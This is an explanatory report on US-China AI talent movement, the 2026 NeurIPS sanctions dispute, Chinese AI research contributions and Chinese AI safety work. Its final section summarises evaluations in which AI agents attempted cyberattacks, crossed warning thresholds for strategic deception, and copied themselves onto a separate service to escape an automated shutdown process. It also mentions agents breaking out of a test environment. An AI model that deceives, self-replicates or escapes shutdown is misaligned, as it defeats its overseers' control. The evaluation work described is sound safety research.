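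The ratio also depends on very few people. If about 1,480 of the sampled authors in the United States were of Chinese origin, a ratio of 30 to 1 implies that about 50 American-origin authors worked in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives only about a dozen. Three more would have lowered that year's ratio from 46 to about 37, so the fall to 30 is weak evidence that the movement of researchers between the countries has become more balanced.

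"American-origin" here means having a first degree from an American university. Carter, the invented Michigan graduate who teaches in Beijing, would be one of the 50. Chen, who was born in Chengdu and studied at MIT, would also count if she took a job in Shanghai. Some of the researchers counted as American in the ratio may therefore be Chinese citizens who went home.

### The people behind DeepSeek

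Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) studied researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* traces where the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers had worked or studied. The latest of these papers, from April 2026, described the company's V4 model. Johnston and Zegart had done the same analysis a year before their update for the 223 researchers named on the first five papers.

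Of the 271 authors whose affiliations were found, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, slightly below the 55.2% in the earlier study. Including the other 85 authors would put the share between 41%, if all of them had been abroad, and 65%, if none had. Someone who took a master's degree in America without publishing anything might also be wrongly counted as never having left.

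Johnston and Zegart identified 31 people who appear on all seven papers and called them the Key Team. Ten of them, about a third, had only Chinese affiliations, compared with just over half of all the authors they could trace. This suggests that foreign experience is more common at DeepSeek's core than among the rest of its staff, but with 31 people, the difference could be partly due to chance.

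The study also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has trouble keeping the researchers it trains.

Their sample can't show this because they started with people who had written papers for a company in Hangzhou, and we would expect most of those people to live in China. The sample could not have included Li, the hypothetical Tsinghua graduate who works for Google in California. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in America and then checked who left, which is the right way to find out how many stay.

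The Hoover study is much better evidence for its other conclusion, that China can now train people for frontier work without sending them abroad. At least 145 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers had no recorded experience outside China. If America stopped admitting Chinese students, the company could still recruit many of the people it needs. The study doesn't show whether the same is true of other Chinese companies.

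### Visas and exit permits

Both governments now restrict the movement of AI researchers. Ma and Yang point to a May 2020 US presidential proclamation that suspended the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers. According to InfoCom, the limits apply to graduate students and researchers with links to institutions involved in military-civil fusion, China's strategy of combining civilian and military technology.

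That proclamation was already in force before NeurIPS 2022, so it could explain the later rise in China's retention rate only if its effect was delayed. A student who could not get a visa for a doctorate in 2021 might have stayed in Beijing and published a first NeurIPS paper there in 2025. Such a delay is plausible because a doctorate takes several years, but Carnegie's figures don't separate people who could not get visas from people who preferred to stay.

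Visa refusals keep Chinese researchers away from conferences in other countries too. IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference, met in Bremen in August 2026. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that China had 669 registrations, the most of any country, but that its reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants. Bo An, an associate chair of the programme committee, said that strict officials at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many visa applications.

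China's restrictions developed more recently. Citing unnamed sources, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that government agencies have begun to require some AI professionals, including founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. China had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. The agencies now choose people by how important they consider them to the country, regardless of rank or employer. In 2025 they had only advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States.

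Chinese officials have reason to worry about losing companies as well as people. Manus, an AI startup founded in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal and reportedly barred two co-founders from leaving China during its investigation.

China's new exit and entry rules came into force in mid-September 2026. Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that they allow the authorities to stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving. InfoCom describes the rules more narrowly, as allowing exit bans of months or years for Chinese citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. On InfoCom's account, a researcher who accepts a job in California would not be covered unless the move also broke export controls.

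Later that month, Bloomberg reported that some founders and executives also had to get approval for their families' travel. 정 (2026) writes in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* that the requirement covers the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work matters to national security. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that even short trips need approval. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the number of families involved is not known.

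The September measures came too late to affect any of the studies. Sheehan and Zhuang collected their data in 2025. Carnegie's researchers recorded workplaces in 2026, but most of the authors they covered had decided where to study or work well before then. The travel approvals that began earlier in 2026 could have made a difference to a few people at most.

It isn't clear whether the new controls will keep more researchers in China. They may stop some people from leaving, but Bloomberg's reporters suggested that ambitious engineers may respond by leaving earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. The rules might also discourage researchers abroad from returning. A researcher in Seattle considering a job in Hangzhou now has to ask whether she could travel freely afterwards, and perhaps whether her husband and children could.

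### Papers with authors in both countries

WIRED, an American technology magazine, found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 2.7%, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. Carnegie's sample, which covers only 40% of the conference, includes about 1,480 Chinese-origin authors who probably worked in the United States. Chinese-origin researchers are a large part of American AI research, but they rarely co-author NeurIPS papers with someone employed in China.

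WIRED's count classifies papers by institution, so a paper Li writes with American colleagues at Google is American, while one she writes with her former professor at Tsinghua is joint. As in the talent counts, the result also depends on whether an American company's laboratory in Beijing is treated as American or Chinese.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that American and Chinese cooperation on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. The share of papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries has declined, and she sees one network forming around China and another around the United States.

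The share of joint papers can fall even if just as many people work together. NeurIPS accepted more than three and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If there had been 141 joint papers in both years, their share would have dropped from almost 10% to under 3%. China's own output has grown particularly fast. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, says that 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025 had corresponding authors based in China, twice the proportion in 2020. Much of that growth came from teams with no foreign members, which lowers the joint share.

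Researchers describe a loss of contact. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was a communications chair of NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that he sees very few collaborations between the countries, if any, and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Another American professor said that although his work is public, he is very careful in dealing with colleagues in China because he fears unwanted attention. The American government has restricted some joint research, and such caution can discourage projects that remain legal.

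Ideas move between the two countries more easily than people or projects do. Teams in both countries read each other's papers, and many American startups build on open-weight models from Chinese companies, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out. Delip Rao, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that this exchange has benefited both sides. It doesn't require joint projects, but it does depend on both sides continuing to publish.

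### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

On 23 March, NeurIPS released the handbook for its 2026 conference. It barred submissions from anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) list, and from anyone the organisers reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with a listed party. The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is based in California and has to follow American sanctions law.

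The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the SDN list. Baptista reports for Reuters that the Treasury often uses it against militants and drug traffickers. Americans generally may not do business with the people and organisations on the list or provide services to them. The NeurIPS foundation counts reviewing, editing and publishing a paper as services, according to its *Institutional Eligibility*.

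The trouble came from a link in the handbook. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the link led to a Treasury search tool that covers more sanctions than NeurIPS has to apply. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the tool's database included companies on the Entity List and on another list of organisations with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

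The Entity List, unlike the SDN list, mainly limits exports of American technology, such as advanced chips, to the organisations named. The Commerce Department keeps the list, which does not prohibit reviewing or publishing those organisations' research. If the organisers had applied the whole database, they would have excluded Huawei and Tencent, whose researchers regularly present at NeurIPS. According to The Wire China, they would also have excluded people who had written papers with researchers at the listed organisations.

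Some coverage confused the lists. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) put Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the SDN list. If they were on that list, the later correction would have made no difference to them. WIRED's account implies that it did make a difference, at least to Huawei, because it describes the corrected rule as narrower than the one that would have affected the company.

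On Wednesday 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, demanded that NeurIPS restore equal rights for all institutions. It asked Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the list when they decide on promotions and assess performance.

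More organisations, including the China Society of Image and Graphics, objected on Thursday 26 March. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and, unlike the CCF, said it would remove NeurIPS from its own list without waiting for a correction, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life.

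The protest extended beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that day that she would not review for NeurIPS. She was neither a citizen of a sanctioned country nor employed by a listed institution, but she considered the policy absurd.

On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would not recognise the conference's papers when researchers applied for CAST projects (Yicai Global, 2026). Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* adds that the money would go to domestic conferences or to international ones that respected Chinese academics. CAST would still acknowledge a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it.

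NeurIPS apologised later that day. It blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers replaced the link and clarified that the ban covers only parties on the SDN list.

NeurIPS's explanation that it made a mistake is believable, even though the timing makes it look as though CAST's boycott forced a change of policy. The original clause already named the SDN list, but the link covered much more, which is the sort of mismatch a mistake would produce. Baptista reports that NeurIPS had also applied the SDN restriction in earlier years. Pressure may well have sped up the correction.

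The correction did not give the CCF everything it had asked for. NeurIPS still excludes organisations on the SDN list, which Tang says includes about 873 Chinese entities. Most of them probably have nothing to do with AI research, but the rule still treats institutions differently according to American sanctions. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked the Treasury for exemptions. There is some precedent for flexibility, since in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under American embargo.

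### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

CAST did not restore its recognition of NeurIPS 2026 papers after the apology. The Wire China spoke to one researcher at a Chinese university who was still unsure whether to submit before the May deadline. A former area chair said that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit because a NeurIPS paper might now look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

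By early October 2026 there seemed to be no public count of Chinese submissions to that year's conference. The boycott was not complete, because the organising committee still included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. But this is little evidence of how many of the thousands of students and professors who faced the decision submitted a paper.

IJCAI offers a rough comparison. Before the 2026 conference, the CCF moved it from category A to category B, which made a paper there less valuable to a Chinese academic. According to Leiphone, more than 4,000 submissions nevertheless came from China, over 60% of the total, and 541 of them were accepted. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated how much the CCF's ratings affect where Chinese researchers submit.

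That may not apply to NeurIPS. Leiphone gives no Chinese figure for the previous year, so submissions might have been even higher without the change. Also, a lower rating only makes a paper count for less, whereas submitting to NeurIPS after a call for a boycott could look disloyal. However, CAST's decision applies only to its own projects, and universities can still reward a NeurIPS paper.

Once a count appears, the most useful comparison will be with counts from other leading AI conferences held in 2026. If China's share fell at NeurIPS but stayed level elsewhere, the dispute would be the likely cause. If it fell everywhere, the cause would have to be broader.

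Some effects may not show up in submissions for several years. A scientist involved in one Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that, in the two weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national scientific bodies asked organisers how to make such conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on social media that Chinese academics could not always depend on rules made by others. If Chinese conferences become good enough, Chinese researchers may send their best work there even without a boycott, and fewer people outside China would then meet them or review their papers.

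## What have Chinese-origin researchers and Chinese institutions contributed to AI?

China's institutions now publish more AI papers than any other country's, and their share of the most-cited work has nearly reached the American share. Chinese-origin researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing devised residual networks, a technique that most large AI models still use. More recently, Chinese companies have found cheaper ways to train and run language models, though American companies accuse several of them of copying from American models.

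### The number of papers

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, to calculate each country's share of AI papers. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, as MacroPolo's ranking of institutions does.

| Share of the world's AI papers | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
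|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union | 29.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

China's share rose sevenfold between 2000 and 2025, but it fell sharply in the early 2010s and was only about a quarter higher in 2025 than in 2010.

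OpenAlex lists authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI papers, so these shares are based on roughly half of the field. The 2025 figures are also provisional because papers from late in the year take time to appear in the catalogue.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts China's share of AI papers in 2024 at 17.8%, compared with Hung's 33.1%. Most of the gap comes from papers whose country is unknown, which made up 39.3% of Stanford's total. Excluding them raises China's share to 29% and the American share from 7.3% to 12%.

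That leaves a difference of about 4 points for China. Stanford uses different software to identify AI papers, counts only those in English, and counts each paper once for every country where any of its authors work. Both studies rely on OpenAlex, so if Chinese papers are more or less likely than others to lack an affiliation, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Papers at leading conferences

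Totals like these count a paper in an obscure journal the same as one at a leading conference, but China does well at the leading conferences too. It overtook the United States in papers at NeurIPS 2025, where Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an AI World analysis that The Wire China cites.

The size of China's lead depends on how one divides the credit. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, analysed more than 5,000 papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the top machine-learning conferences. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports that among the 50 institutions with the most papers, those in mainland China had about 44% of the total, American ones about 32% and Hong Kong ones 7.7%. Tsinghua had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford.

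In that count, every institution named on a paper gets full credit for it. A paper by researchers from three Chinese universities and Stanford therefore adds three to China's total and one to America's. When Lopushanskyy split the credit for each paper instead, mainland China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

The lead may have vanished because Chinese papers more often name several institutions. But the two sets of figures also probably cover different institutions. The first leaves 24% for everyone outside mainland China and the United States, while the second leaves almost 44%, which suggests that the second set extends well beyond the top 50. The lead may instead have vanished because the United States has more contributors further down the list.

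The headline comes from a social media post by a self-described Silicon Valley entrepreneur, who reached his half-joking conclusion by adding Hong Kong, Singapore and Chinese-American researchers to China's total. Lopushanskyy's data can't support that sum because they record where authors work, not their ancestry or education.

### How often other researchers cite the work

Hung calls a paper high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers. In 2025, China had about 48% of these papers and about 38% of all AI papers. The United States had 13% to 14% of the high-impact papers and 15% to 16% of the total. These shares imply that a Chinese paper was roughly one and a half times as likely as an American one to be high-impact. They differ slightly from the world shares in the table because they cover only 11 countries and the European Union, and count France, Germany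 and Spain twice.

In Stanford's figures for 2024, however, American papers received on average about one and a half times as many citations as Chinese ones. China had 17.8% of papers and 20.6% of citations, while the United States had 7.3% and 12.6%.

Both results could be right. A few famous papers can raise a country's average without changing how many of its papers reach the top quarter. Stanford's total may also include citations to older papers, from years when the United States had a larger share of the field. Hung's 2025 papers had been out for a year at most. Early citations often come from nearby researchers working on the same problem, so a large research community can receive more of them partly because of its size.

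Hung reports that Chinese papers from 2025 averaged about 38 citations and American papers about 15. This result looks doubtful because very few papers receive 38 citations in their first year. The underlying data may contain an error.

Stanford's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year is a narrower measure. The number with an author in the United States fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number with an author in China rose from 33 to 41. Almost all of China's gain came in 2024, and that year's list may change as citations accumulate. Stanford counts Hong Kong's 15 papers separately, and adding them to China's 41 would count papers with authors in both places twice.

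### Which models other people use

Another sign of influence is whether people build on a country's models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

Some of these papers used only one family of models, often as a tool for studying something else. In the first half of 2026, 22% of this group used Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and 3% used DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44%, down from 81% in 2023. Among papers that used several families, usually to compare them, Qwen appeared in 62%, almost as many as GPT.

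Much of this demand comes from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. Researchers in the second group could easily have chosen other models. They may have used Chinese ones because they are free and run on researchers' own computers, so the 9% figure is better evidence of usefulness than of technical leadership.

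Companies outside China use these models too. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. He also said that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen.

The United States still produces more of the models that experts consider important. Stanford HAI uses a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The 2025 list had 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Alibaba had 11, just behind Google's 12. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio. The counts are probably higher because Epoch keeps adding models.

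### Residual networks

Kaiming He earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. In 2015 he and three colleagues there, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, introduced the residual network, or ResNet. Their paper is the most-cited of this century, according to a Nature ranking reported by 凤凰网.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In an image network, early layers might detect edges and later ones whole objects. Adding layers should let a network recognise more complicated things, but beyond a certain depth, results got worse. Kaiming He's team compared an ordinary 56-layer network with a 20-layer one, and the deeper network made more errors even on its training images.

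This was puzzling because the deeper network could in principle match the shallower one. Its first 20 layers could do the same work, and the other 36 could pass the result along unchanged. But training failed to find that solution. An ordinary layer has to rebuild its whole output from its input, and it is hard for the layer to learn to copy its input exactly.

To fix this, the team added the input of a small group of layers to the group's output. If the input is *x* and the layers compute *F(x)*, the group passes on *F(x) + x*. Suppose the input is 5 and the best output would be 5.2. Ordinary layers have to produce 5.2, but these only have to produce the difference, or residual, of 0.2. If the best output is the same as the input, they can learn to output zero.

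The addition also helps with training. A network learns by working backwards from its errors, and each layer multiplies the correction signal by its rate of change. If each layer's rate is 0.5, ten layers shrink the signal to about a thousandth. With the shortcut, the rate for each group becomes 1 plus the rate of *F*, so the signal can get through even when the rate of *F* is close to zero.

The team used this design to train networks of 152 layers and won the leading image-recognition competition of 2015. Researchers in Switzerland had published a related design with adjustable gates on the shortcuts earlier that year, but the plain addition was simpler and became standard. The language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini use it in every layer.

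The ResNet researchers were of Chinese origin and worked in Beijing, but for an American company. Whether ResNet counts as a Chinese or an American contribution therefore depends on whether credit goes by where the work was done or where the company is based. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in a student newspaper, treats ResNet as the work of an American outpost and argues that Chinese universities in those years mostly adapted American inventions. Kaiming He, one of the ResNet researchers, is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

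Microsoft continued to work closely with Chinese institutions after ResNet. The company alphaXiv found that Microsoft had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018, more than any other company (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

### DeepSeek's methods

Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and partly because Chinese companies have less money. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He argues that these limits have pushed Chinese laboratories to concentrate on efficiency, and DeepSeek's best-known techniques are designed to improve it.

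One of these is a version of the mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about 5.5%, for any one token. This greatly reduces the computation, although the machines still have to store the whole model.

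The mixture-of-experts idea dates from the early 1990s, and researchers at Google had applied it to large language models years before DeepSeek improved it. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their machines idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, but that could interfere with learning the language. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a simpler correction, which slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones until the load is balanced.

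A second technique, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, reduces the computation needed to process long documents. Attention is the step in which a model determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Normally it compares each token with all those before it, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion. DeepSeek added a quick first pass that scores the earlier tokens and selects the top 2,048, which cuts the number of full comparisons for such a text to about 200 million. The first pass still covers every earlier token, but scoring a token takes much less computation than a full comparison. Chan says that other Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, have adopted the method.

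In January 2025, DeepSeek also published a method for training models to reason. It trained a model called R1-Zero through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, and a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. If one attempt in four is correct, that attempt scores 1, the others score 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempt more likely, because it scored above the average, and the steps in the other three less likely.

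DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier but kept most of its method secret. Researchers elsewhere could study DeepSeek's method and try to reproduce it.

Other Chinese companies have worked on similar problems. Moonshot AI released a model that stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which cuts the memory they need to about a quarter but may reduce accuracy. American companies are also working on such compression, and Chan claims only that efficiency is more central to research in China.

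Delip Rao, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the network design behind today's models, while DeepSeek and Alibaba changed other practices in the industry.

### Inside American laboratories

Chinese-origin researchers also contribute to AI through American companies and universities. Sheehan and Zhuang wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that studies of top papers show these researchers contributing at least as much to American AI output as researchers from the United States. This fits the 2022 NeurIPS figures, in which the two groups were almost equal in number at American institutions.

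Much less is known about particular companies. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 recruits. Metz and Tan report that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo that The New York Times had seen. Thorbecke (2025), in *Chinese education is driving advances that America should envy*, reports that eight of 12 recruits had degrees from universities in mainland China. Her 12 included Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had just hired from Apple. She seems to have added him to the original 11, so the two reports are probably not independent.

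The leaked list that put the Chinese share at half probably covered a larger group. All three figures describe the laboratory around the time it opened, when Meta was recruiting a small number of very well-known people. They don't show who works there now or who does most of the research.

The Economist's figure of 15% for OpenAI's GPT-5 includes people who went to China only for a later degree. The share with a first degree from China is therefore at most 15% among the contributors whose education The Economist could trace. If it couldn't trace everyone's, the share for the whole team could be higher or lower.

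People also guess researchers' ethnicity from their appearance. 凤凰网 reports that after OpenAI presented an image model in an April 2026 livestream, social media users claimed that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman, its chief executive, were ethnically Chinese. Even if they were right, this would not show where those researchers grew up or studied.

### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

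Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer might send hundreds of thousands of questions to an American model, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, in which networks of accounts hid who was querying the models. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* reports that neither Z.ai nor Moonshot has commented on Anthropic's accusation. People at Chinese developers told its reporters that distillation is common around the world, and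 acknowledged that some Chinese companies might use it more aggressively than American ones.

The American companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but three of them have made similar claims and people in the Chinese industry partly accept the point. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place. It is much less clear how much it helped. Anthropic can see how many questions an account asked, but it can't see what another company did with the answers or how much worse that company's model would have been without them.

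Chan told the committee that distillation was serious but did "not fully explain" China's progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek's designs support his second point. A model's answers don't reveal how its attention works or how it divides work among its experts, so a competitor can't learn those techniques through distillation.

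But those techniques mostly save computing power. A company could invent a better form of attention and still get much of its model's programming skill from Claude, Anthropic's model, so original engineering doesn't rule out heavy distillation. R1-Zero is better evidence against it, because its rewards came from checking answers rather than from imitating a stronger model. But R1-Zero started from a model trained on web text, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of that text came from OpenAI's models.

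Chan's remaining evidence is weaker. Citing Sheehan and Zhuang, he pointed out that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the authors at NeurIPS in 2022. But that figure is based on where researchers earned their first degree. Only 28% of the authors were at Chinese institutions, and many of the Chinese researchers elsewhere were helping to build the American models that Chinese companies are accused of copying.

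A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, and compare the results. Only the companies accused of distillation could run it, and they have little reason to publish what they found.

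## What AI safety research and regulation exist in China?

China has researchers who can test advanced models for dangerous abilities, but its leading companies publish few safety results. It regulates AI services heavily, though its binding rules mostly deal with content and harm to users. Officials now warn openly that AI could escape human control. By early November 2026, those warnings had led to guidance and a draft standard, but China still had no binding rule that based a developer's duties on its model's capabilities.

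### How much safety research is there?

Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore, is the usual source on this subject. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Some dealt with unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model). Others looked at misuse in biology and chemistry, or tested models for signs of power-seeking.

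Ninety papers in half a year isn't many for the country that publishes the most AI papers. The count is also more than two years old and covers only China, so it can't show how China compares with the United States or Britain.

The field has grown since then, according to *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Newer groups include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences to produce *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks.

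ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle is a lack of money. Independent safety organisations in China have almost no funding, and there are only a handful of jobs outside underfunded doctoral programmes. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, so one or two interested donors could pay for a sizeable field. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and officials are wary of private donors who set their own agenda. That leaves most of the work to state-backed laboratories, universities and companies.

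### What Shanghai AI Laboratory tested

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the most detailed Chinese tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Its method, developed with Concordia, uses red lines to mark outcomes that the two organisations consider unacceptable and yellow lines to give early warning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception.

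Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work in February 2026, in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. For cyberattacks they gave AI agents 32 tasks in isolated test environments:

- 17 tasks had a single machine with one known vulnerability.
- Seven had several machines, in most cases including some that were secure, so the agent had to work out which to attack.
- Five required the agent to break into one machine and use it to reach others.
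- Three put a firewall, which filters out malicious requests, in front of the vulnerable application.

Each agent had five attempts at each task. The overall score weights the four task groups at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an overall score of about 0.335. It solved ten of the 17 single-machine tasks (0.59) and scored 0.37, 0.133 and 0.333 on the other groups. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the strongest Chinese model at 0.190, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 0.161. No agent completed the longest chain of attacks.

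Liu and colleagues report inconsistent results for the three firewall tasks. They write that every model failed all three, but their table shows one success each for three models, including China's MiniMax-M2.1. The conclusion also mentions seven models, while the table lists ten, so some of the text may be left over from an earlier version. Claude's score falls to about 0.27 if the text is right, but the table would mean that an open-weight Chinese model got past a firewall of the kind that protects real websites.

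Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat from high-level autonomous cyberattacks remained low, but this is out of date for the strongest systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

A second experiment tested self-replication. The agent ran as a service on a group of computers and was instructed to keep that service available, while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process would not shut down.

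Eighteen of the 21 model versions started at least one new copy in some trials, but only seven ever completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed it in 70% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20% and created far more copies than necessary.

These results show what the models could do when their instructions gave them a reason to copy themselves, not whether they would do it unprompted. In the successful run that Liu and colleagues published, the agent started a new service from a stored software image on the same group of computers. Moving a model's parameters to an outside machine would be much harder. The models in this experiment were also old by February 2026.

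The most useful comparison between Chinese and American models tested agents that could draw on public code repositories, some containing malicious code, to build their own tools. Without a warning, attacks succeeded 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A simple safety reminder cut the rate to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and to 21% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The rate fell only from 88% to 87% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and stayed at 89% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

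A state-backed Chinese laboratory published results that made named Chinese companies look bad, which is encouraging for potential collaborators. It can also build realistic tests and run them on models from both countries. Its researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of the models than they did.

### Guidance for open-weight models

Chinese developers have more experience to offer on open-weight models than on any other subject, since many of the leading ones release their models this way. In November 2026, five people from Concordia and three from the company Z.ai published guidance on the risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the developer of such a model can't recall it, see who is using it or make anyone install a fix.

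Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before releasing a model for others to run. A company that runs its own model can tolerate more dangerous abilities because it can block users and monitor requests. To decide how much stricter the limits should be, the researchers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm.

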